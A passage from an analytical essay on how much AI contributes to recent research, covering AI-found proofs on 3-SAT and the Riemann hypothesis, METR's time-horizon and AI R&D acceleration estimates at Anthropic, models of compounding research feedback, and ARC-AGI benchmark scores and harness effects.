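The third case had the least human involvement. A 3-SAT problem has n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each mentioning three of the variables, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The question is whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis this was unavoidable, meaning that for some fixed δ > 0, no method could always finish in less than 2^(δn) steps.

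OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows, so it eventually falls below δn for any δ. The method also counts the solutions. According to the paper's statement of provenance, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", using 14 million output tokens, or around ten million words. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

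People had still done much of the preparation. Computer scientists had formulated the hypothesis 27 years earlier and shown why it mattered, and the paper cites 92 earlier works. Anthropic had built and trained the model and was paying for the run. The provenance statement omits who chose the problem and what the prompt was. The prompt matters because most specialists believed the hypothesis, so asking the model to refute it would have given it a useful hint. If the request was to settle the question either way, the model had to decide whether to pursue a proof or a refutation.

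The statement also omits how many other problems the model attempted without success. That number affects how reliably we should expect such results. It doesn't affect who had the idea, because a person with a proof checker can pick out one correct proof among a thousand failed attempts without understanding any of them.

Still, by Anthropic's account, the model chose the strategy, found the key idea and worked out the algorithm without human guidance. The multiplier formula from the arithmetic of uplift can't describe those three steps, because it gives zero output when a person contributes nothing, and the model did produce output.

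Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) objects to how the proof was checked, quoting Anthropic's statement that AI models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. But Lean verified the formal proof, and the AI reviewers also compared the formal proof with the printed version, so a mistake by them might leave an error in the paper without invalidating the theorem. OpenAI recruited three academics, who are organising a human review without pay.

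People also did some of the work of explaining. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated how large a problem must be before OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every possibility, which OpenAI's paper had left out. The problem must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits, so the algorithm has no practical use. Szeider also found that OpenAI's Lean theorem correctly states a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Hexagon, the repository that hosts Anthropic's paper, labels human understanding of the paper as "some parts".

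| Step | Riemann hypothesis | Lattice Standard Model | 3-SAT (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People | People posed it; the prompt is unpublished |
| Choosing a strategy | Mainly Alpöge | Craig, then revised with Astra and experts | Claude |
| Finding the key idea | Both, with Claude ahead near the end | Unclear | Claude |
| Carrying it out | Mainly Claude | Mainly Astra | Claude |
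| Checking | Lean, with people confirming the statement | Lean, AI agents and physicists | Lean and AI reviewers |
| Explaining | People with AI, unfinished | Craig, rewriting Astra's draft | Researchers with Claude |

The machines did most in the middle of the table. People supplied all three problems, and these were problems whose importance nobody doubted.

### Could Claude have proved it alone?

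The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have achieved it by itself. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work. Marcus quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, as saying that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". The work also relied on the proof assistant Lean and its mathematical library, which contains more than two million lines that people wrote over many years. Marcus doubts that the approach will carry over to biology, business or robotics, which have nothing similar.

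Alpöge's account supports much of this. He says he guided the work to the right setting, and there is no reason to think that part was easy. Marcus's statement that he has heard of no new techniques in the proof is less convincing, since Alpöge describes several.

His claim that AI could not have done it alone also goes further than the evidence. Alpöge and Claude succeeded together, which shows that his guidance was enough, but nobody gave the same model the same six weeks without him. The trials of software developers also didn't measure what the AI would have produced by itself.

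The closest thing to that measurement came in August. MindStudio, describing Anthropic's account, says that Jared Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an internal Claude model to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis and then mostly sent encouragement. The model failed to prove it, but it raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

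This is weak evidence for Marcus. The work succeeded only when an expert was involved, but the later effort also had the mathematics that OpenAI released in October, and perhaps a better model and more computing power. The August attempt also showed some independence of a kind missing from the table. Claude was asked for one theorem and came back with a different one. According to Anthropic, it also volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a number theorist validate them, which is a small step towards choosing what is worth reporting.

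Mowshowitz also asks how much Alpöge mattered, and shows how badly people had judged what was possible. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. When asked about an effort of this level, Claude itself gave it a 0.05% chance of working within 40 days. These forecasts don't separate Alpöge's contribution from Claude's, but they are a good reason to distrust confident statements about what AI can't do.

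Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Marcus. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test. He adds that earlier successes might have come from solving famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but people had named this one in advance. Both men think success depends on being able to check the answer. They disagree about how much valuable work outside mathematics can be checked, which one theorem can't settle.

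Marcus also argues that AGI can't have arrived, because an AGI wouldn't have needed the human mathematician. That standard is too strict. Under the working definition, an AGI can do nearly all the cognitive work people can, and no person proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years. A system could need help with the proof and still be an AGI, although there are better reasons to doubt that present systems qualify.

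### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could settle much of the argument over Alpöge's contribution by repeating the work with less expert guidance. They would need the model as it was before the announcement, without internet access, because later models may have been trained on the proof. In some runs, the model would get only the statement of the hypothesis. In others, it would get encouragement from a non-mathematician, advice from a doctoral student in number theory, or Alpöge's simplified setting with no further help. Every run would have the same amount of computing and the same earlier literature.

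If unguided runs succeeded about as often as guided ones, Claude could have chosen the strategy without Alpöge. If only the runs with his simplified setting succeeded, that setting was probably what the model lacked. If every run failed, Marcus's case would be much stronger, though not conclusive. After 20 straight failures, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 runs about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

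An easier version of this test is possible if Anthropic kept the conversations and the model's weights. It could go back to each of Alpöge's messages, replace it with "keep going", and let the model continue from there. Alpöge was needed wherever the work then failed, and his other messages had only given permission or encouragement. The same test would work on Craig's conversations with Astra, and might locate the missing step in his proof.

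Either experiment would concern a single theorem. To learn how much expert guidance matters in general, researchers could take several dozen open problems of similar difficulty and randomly assign an expert, a non-expert or nobody to guide the model on each one. The problems would probably have to be easier than the Riemann hypothesis, because researchers would learn little about guidance if nearly every attempt failed.

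### How long agents can work unaided

METR has a more routine measure of autonomy, the time horizon. It gives AI agents tasks whose difficulty it rates by how long a skilled person takes to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A simple version of the curve that METR fits is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P(t) is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and b says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is one half. With h = 40 hours and b = 1, the agent would complete 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of tasks that take 160 hours. The horizon refers to the person's time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

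Horizons have grown quickly. In March, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after it, had one of about 12. In January, her median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours. METR published its latest update on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

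The exact time horizons are uncertain. For Opus 4.6 the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long and had to estimate how much time people would need for some of them. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that systematic errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

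Equal multiples of the time horizon also represent different amounts of progress. William Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for developers than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

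A long horizon is also weak evidence of ability at the first and last of the six steps. METR chooses the task, describes it and decides what counts as success, so the agent has to work out how to do the task, but not whether it is worth doing. Someone who delegates week-long tasks at 50% reliability must also find out which ones succeeded, which may take seconds with an automatic test and days without one.

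METR has begun to test work of the second kind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of their November update that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth knowing about a system, which is close to choosing a research problem. The result suggests that models are still weak at this step, although it depends on the judgement of METR's staff, because nobody has an automatic check for whether an evaluation is useful.

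## When AI speeds up the research that improves AI

AI research differs from translation or customer support because it produces better AI. A researcher who works three times as fast with AI can finish a better model sooner, and that model may speed up the next round of research by more than three times. In the multiplier formula Y = mH, m was fixed, but AI research increases m.

Faster research doesn't by itself count against the multiplier claim, because a company could progress very quickly with AI that only multiplies what people do. If m rises from 3 to 30, people with AI produce ten times as much as before, but the formula still gives zero for a laboratory with no people. To refute the claim, one would have to show that the research continues without people.

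### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how far this process has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

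METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public measurement behind this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

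When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

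Many specialists had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could suggest a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out this reading.

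### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's policy for handling dangerous capabilities sets a standard for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the standard's two conditions. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or the company must expect them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than more compute or other inputs.

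In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. Her reading is reasonable, but METR's confidence interval extends well below and well above 2, so the measurement can't establish whether the company has met the threshold.

Anthropic's private estimate was also closer to the threshold than its public statement suggested. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers from that version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated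 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### From 1.9 to an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7

The threshold requires AI to be the cause, so it matters how much of the acceleration would remain without the other factors. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has estimated this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. A short calculation gives the same figure. The index is rising at 1.9 times the old pace, so the acceleration is the extra 0.9, and AI gets 80% of that:

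1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Splitting the credit multiplicatively instead of additively gives 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67, which also rounds to 1.7. The inputs affect the result much more than this choice does. If the index had risen only 1.4 times as fast, the AI-caused speed-up would be 1.32. If the index had risen 1.9 times as fast but AI had caused half of the acceleration, the speed-up would be 1.45.

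The group had not expected a figure like 1.7 so soon. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

### Why the researchers must be faster still

Making AI progress 1.7 times faster is a much bigger change than making staff 1.7 times more productive, because researchers' work is only part of what makes models better. Cotra works through the case in which the pace of progress doubles.

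A model's capability depends on training compute and on algorithms, which determine how much the developer gets out of that compute. Researchers call the product of the two effective compute. Suppose it used to double twice a year, once because the company added hardware and once because its algorithms improved. Doubling that pace would mean four doublings a year. If added hardware still accounts for one, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before to account for the rest. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but works with 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

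Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which need compute of their own. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, tripling the left-hand side requires nine times as much labour, so her range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and later ones take more work. Without that last adjustment, the same assumptions imply that an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7 would require 3.4 doublings a year, 2.4 of them from algorithms, and that researchers would have to be nearly six times as productive.

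Cotra says a tenfold uplift would be like each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside. She warns against picturing it as ten colleagues for every researcher, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

That agreement is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own research showing that it is hard to get well-judged answers to such surveys. Cotra's figure depends on the square root. If labour mattered more than experiment compute, a smaller uplift would be enough.

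METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides a little direct experimental evidence. Researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6 in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everybody had AI and worked on the same task, which avoids the problem of held-back tasks in METR's trials with software developers. The pilot compares one model with another, so the uplift over working without AI should be larger. If Opus 4.6 already made someone 3 times as fast on such a task as working without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 5.4 times as fast.

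### Where multiplying ends

A laboratory could have an uplift of 10, or even 100, and still come to a halt if its researchers left, so none of these figures marks the point at which people stop being necessary. Lifland and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a Superhuman AI Researcher as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the best human team in the world without any AI.

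In the earlier formulas, A becomes greater than H at this point, where H stands for the best human team. The multiplier formula has no A, so it can't describe a company that would make this choice. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) has a similar definition for programming. It defines an Automated Coder as AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

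By this definition, AI can no longer be only a multiplier after that point, but people may still improve the results for some years before it becomes a complete substitute. In freestyle chess, people were still useful in 2005, eight years after a computer beat Kasparov in a match.

The test also compares whole workforces, so a company might choose the AI because it could run a million copies cheaply, even if each copy had worse ideas than a good human researcher. Passing the test would show that AI research could continue without human researchers, but not how original any single result was or whether the same systems could run a hospital.

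By this standard, the most important work at Anthropic still depends on people. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The multiplier view fairly describes that work today, even though the company as a whole moves about twice as fast.

### When acceleration compounds and when it fades

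Even if AI took over all the research, progress might not keep accelerating. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable models provide more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he asks whether the loop is strong enough to speed itself up when the amount of computing hardware stays the same.

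In many models the answer depends on a number called r, which measures how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If efficiency has grown at 60% a year while inputs grew at 40%, then r, the ratio of the two growth rates, is 1.5. The acceleration compounds if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

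A simple version shows why. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of software efficiency makes the AI workforce twice as productive. The next doubling needs more work than the last, because the easier ideas have gone. It needs 2^(1/r) times as much. The time each doubling takes is therefore multiplied by

2^(1/r) / 2

With r = 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work, but the workforce gets through twice as much each month, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much work and takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the following ones go like this:

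| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 2, half the effort from fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6 | 48 | 6 |
| All four | 15.4 months | 24 months | 90 months | 24 months |

Taken literally, r = 2 would produce infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, so some limit would have to stop them. With r = 0.5, the models still improve, but AI's help never catches up with the growing difficulty of the work.

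The last column adds Cotra's assumption that experiments matter as much as labour. With hardware fixed, doubling the AI workforce then multiplies total effort by only 1.41. An r of 2, which led to rapid compounding in the first column, is now just enough to keep progress steady.

We can't tell from METR's assessment which column to expect, because Anthropic still has human researchers and is still adding hardware. Davidson thinks the assessment shows that better models supply much more research labour than he had believed, and that it gives a little more reason to think the other two stages are strong. He now thinks an accelerating loop is more likely than he did before, but says it could still go either way. He is less convinced than the AI Futures Project.

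Measuring r is difficult too, because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have risen by a factor of 3.3. But when hardware is fixed, nobody can run the new algorithms at the larger scale. At the 2025 scale, they might match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a gain of only a factor of 2.5.

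Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, but if r is near 1, it could determine whether the acceleration compounds or fades. For example, if research inputs tripled over the same year, the first measurement would give an r of about 1.10 (log 3.33 / log 3), which implies that the acceleration compounds. The second would give about 0.83, which implies that it fades.

### Hidden evidence and well-specified tasks

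METR's conclusions call for caution because outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind them. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

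METR could state its main conclusions freely and say what kinds of evidence were missing, which makes its account better than an ordinary company announcement. There are still other reasons to want a second opinion. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic, which they declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

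The redactions weaken the case for the 80% more than for the 1.9, because the rise in benchmark scores is at least partly public, whereas METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are not. I would therefore trust the acceleration more than its cause, and the estimate of 1.7 depends on both. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and track such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That should help, provided the evaluators can publish enough for others to check.

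A second doubt is that the models could have doubled their pace on the index's tests without doubling it on work that nobody has clearly defined. The index uses well-specified tasks, the kind at which reinforcement learning most readily improves models, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. METR itself calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

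Much AI research is well specified. A researcher can measure whether a program runs faster or a new training method gives a better score. AI that improved only at such work could still speed up the field considerably. It would be less likely to become a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a researcher must also decide which methods are worth trying.

### Computing power and research judgement

Compute could limit the loop in another way, and may already account for some of the acceleration. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but researchers also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. He uses a model of Greenblatt's:

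software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive and the company also quadruples research compute. Progress becomes four times as fast, with labour contributing a factor of about 2.14 and compute a factor of about 1.87. Labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% reduces AI's direct share to 44%, and the speed-up caused by AI from 1.7 to about 1.4.

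Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, but Anthropic may not have found that much, because chips are expensive and those used for experiments can't serve customers at the same time. One could also argue that AI caused the extra spending, since more experiments were worth running only because AI had made them quick to write. That is a fair reply about the past year, but it is less helpful for predicting a feedback loop with fixed hardware, where a company can't match each gain in labour with more chips.

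Davidson thinks METR's result counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. The result is still consistent with a milder version, in which compute eventually caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

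If compute is scarce, judgement about which experiments to run becomes more valuable. A laboratory that has enough compute for 100 large experiments gains little from an AI that proposes 10,000 unless something can pick out the promising ones. At present, people seem to do most of this selection.

It is unclear how good the models already are at research judgement. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their forecasting model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, AI's research judgement in the median run had reached the level of a median researcher by September. But they inferred that level from the speed-up rather than measuring what the AI can do. The speed-up could instead have come mostly from faster coding and more experiments, with people still choosing among them.

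## General intelligence as the ability to learn new skills

A measurement of research speed, like a score on a mathematics test, shows what an AI system can do after training. In 2019 François Chollet argued that such skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough practice or built-in knowledge. A chess program can become very strong this way without getting better at anything else. Its rating then reflects what its developers supplied as much as its ability to cope with something new.

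Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to master a task it was not prepared for. For each task, his formula takes the difficulty of getting from what the system has seen to what the task demands. It divides this by the knowledge the system started with plus the experience it has had since, and then averages the results over many tasks. A simplified version for one task is

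efficiency = skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game, and each ends up winning 80% of its games against the same opponents. Both begin with 10 units of relevant knowledge. The first practises for 90 units and the second for 9,990. The second has also met most of the situations that will come up, so it has less generalising left to do. Put the difficulty at 0.5 for the first system and 0.1 for the second:

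First system: 0.8 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.004

Second system: 0.8 × 0.1 / 10,000 = 0.000008

A leaderboard would show a tie, but the first system is 500 times as efficient.

Chollet's full version expresses these quantities through the length of the shortest computer program that would do the job. No general method can find that length, so researchers have to use cruder measures. They also have to decide what counts as experience. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and someone reading for eight hours a day would need more than 3,000 lifetimes to read that much. A language model is a very inefficient learner if all of that text counts, but it might beat a person if only practice on the new task counts. People also start with a brain that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping, and nobody knows how to convert that into tokens.

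The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. This is probably the right way to treat Chollet's measure, because a slow learner who ends up with deep understanding is also intelligent.

### What the ARC tests ask of a test-taker

Chollet designed the ARC tests to be hard to do well on through extensive training alone. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs them. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The second grid in each pair results from applying a hidden rule to the first, such as recolouring each shape according to how many holes it has. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about five minutes per task on average. *ARC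 Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task was solved by at least two people without special training.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions about the controls or how to win. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

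The score depends on how many actions the player takes. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each completed level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number taken by a fairly good human player seeing the game for the first time. If h is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%. The formula leaves out the time an AI spends thinking, the computing it uses and everything it learned in training. It measures only the last term in Chollet's denominator, the experience of the new task.

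ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that each person can solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion if at least two finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From 3% to nearly everything

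Scores on both tests rose very quickly. Chollet and colleagues recorded the first result in this table. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores, quoting ARC Prize for GPT-6.2 Astra's scores.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Leading models | – | under 1% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7.8% | – |
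| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 79% | – |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a slightly higher standard score, 81.2%, in the results the foundation released on 4 December. Programs entered in the foundation's competition must run offline on limited hardware, but their best score on ARC-AGI-2 still rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

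The rise has at least three possible explanations. The models may have become better at learning unfamiliar things, developers may have trained them for this kind of puzzle, or people may have built the missing intelligence into the software around the model. Each probably explains part of the rise.

### Training for the format

ARC-AGI-2 is vulnerable to training because a program can check its answers. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of new grid puzzles, then train on the solutions that pass the check. After that, the puzzles in the real test are no longer very new to the model, even if it has never seen them.

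The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that something like this happened with both earlier ARC tests, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This shows the model had learned about the format, but not how much that knowledge helped.

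Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Leading language models are thousands of times larger, and a model this small couldn't hold a sensible conversation. Yet it scored roughly twelve times as high as o3 had a year and a half earlier, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. Since a narrow system can do this well, the 95.8% alone is weak evidence of a general ability to learn.

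ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because only 25 of its games are public, and its developers deliberately made the 110 hidden games different from those. To limit repetition, they also treated two games as too similar if one program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate programs.

A determined developer could still commission thousands of games with the same grid and keys to train its models, and ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data. Scores rose sharply in the months after ARC Prize published the format, as they would if developers had done this. But models also improved more widely over the same months, so the timing is only weak evidence of such training.

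Results on other games add a little evidence. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model may have known the first Slay the Spire well, so the sequel was only modestly unfamiliar. A better test would use a format that developers hadn't seen before they trained their models, and the jump in scores would be most informative on the first day.

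### Forgetting after every move

The same model can score very differently depending on its harness, the software around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI announced Astra with a score of 99.9%, while ARC Prize's standard harness gave 62.7%. Someone who thinks AI only multiplies human ability could credit the 37-point difference to the people who wrote the higher-scoring harness.

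Some harnesses contain human solutions. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. People had evidently supplied a strategy that suited the first game but didn't carry over to the second.

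By contrast, the adapted setup that produced Astra's 99.9% restores the model's memory without giving it a strategy. OpenAI had looked into the memory loss in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on what look like children's puzzles. In the standard setup, the model lost its private reasoning after every move. It could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

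OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from earlier moves and summarised old material when space ran out, a step called compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much text. People playing the same games remember their earlier reasoning, so the adapted setup seems the fairer comparison.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contains more evidence that memory was the main problem. In the standard setup, Astra's score varied between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the adapted setup, where the model could remember its own thoughts, extra reasoning made hardly any difference. The score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, and it was 96.7% at the setting labelled "none".

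ARC Prize reasonably defends the standard setup on the grounds that the same minimal interface makes models from different companies comparable. The setup also tests whether a model can judge what is worth writing down, which is a useful skill, but this means the 62.7% result measures learning and note-taking together.

General-purpose harnesses can help older models as well. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.16% to 99.95% with its product in a test it ran itself, presumably on the easier public games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open model that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The agents tried short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts. The model's weights did not change in response to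 the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own. People made most of those choices, but they hadn't seen the rules the agents recorded.

### What Astra learned in the games

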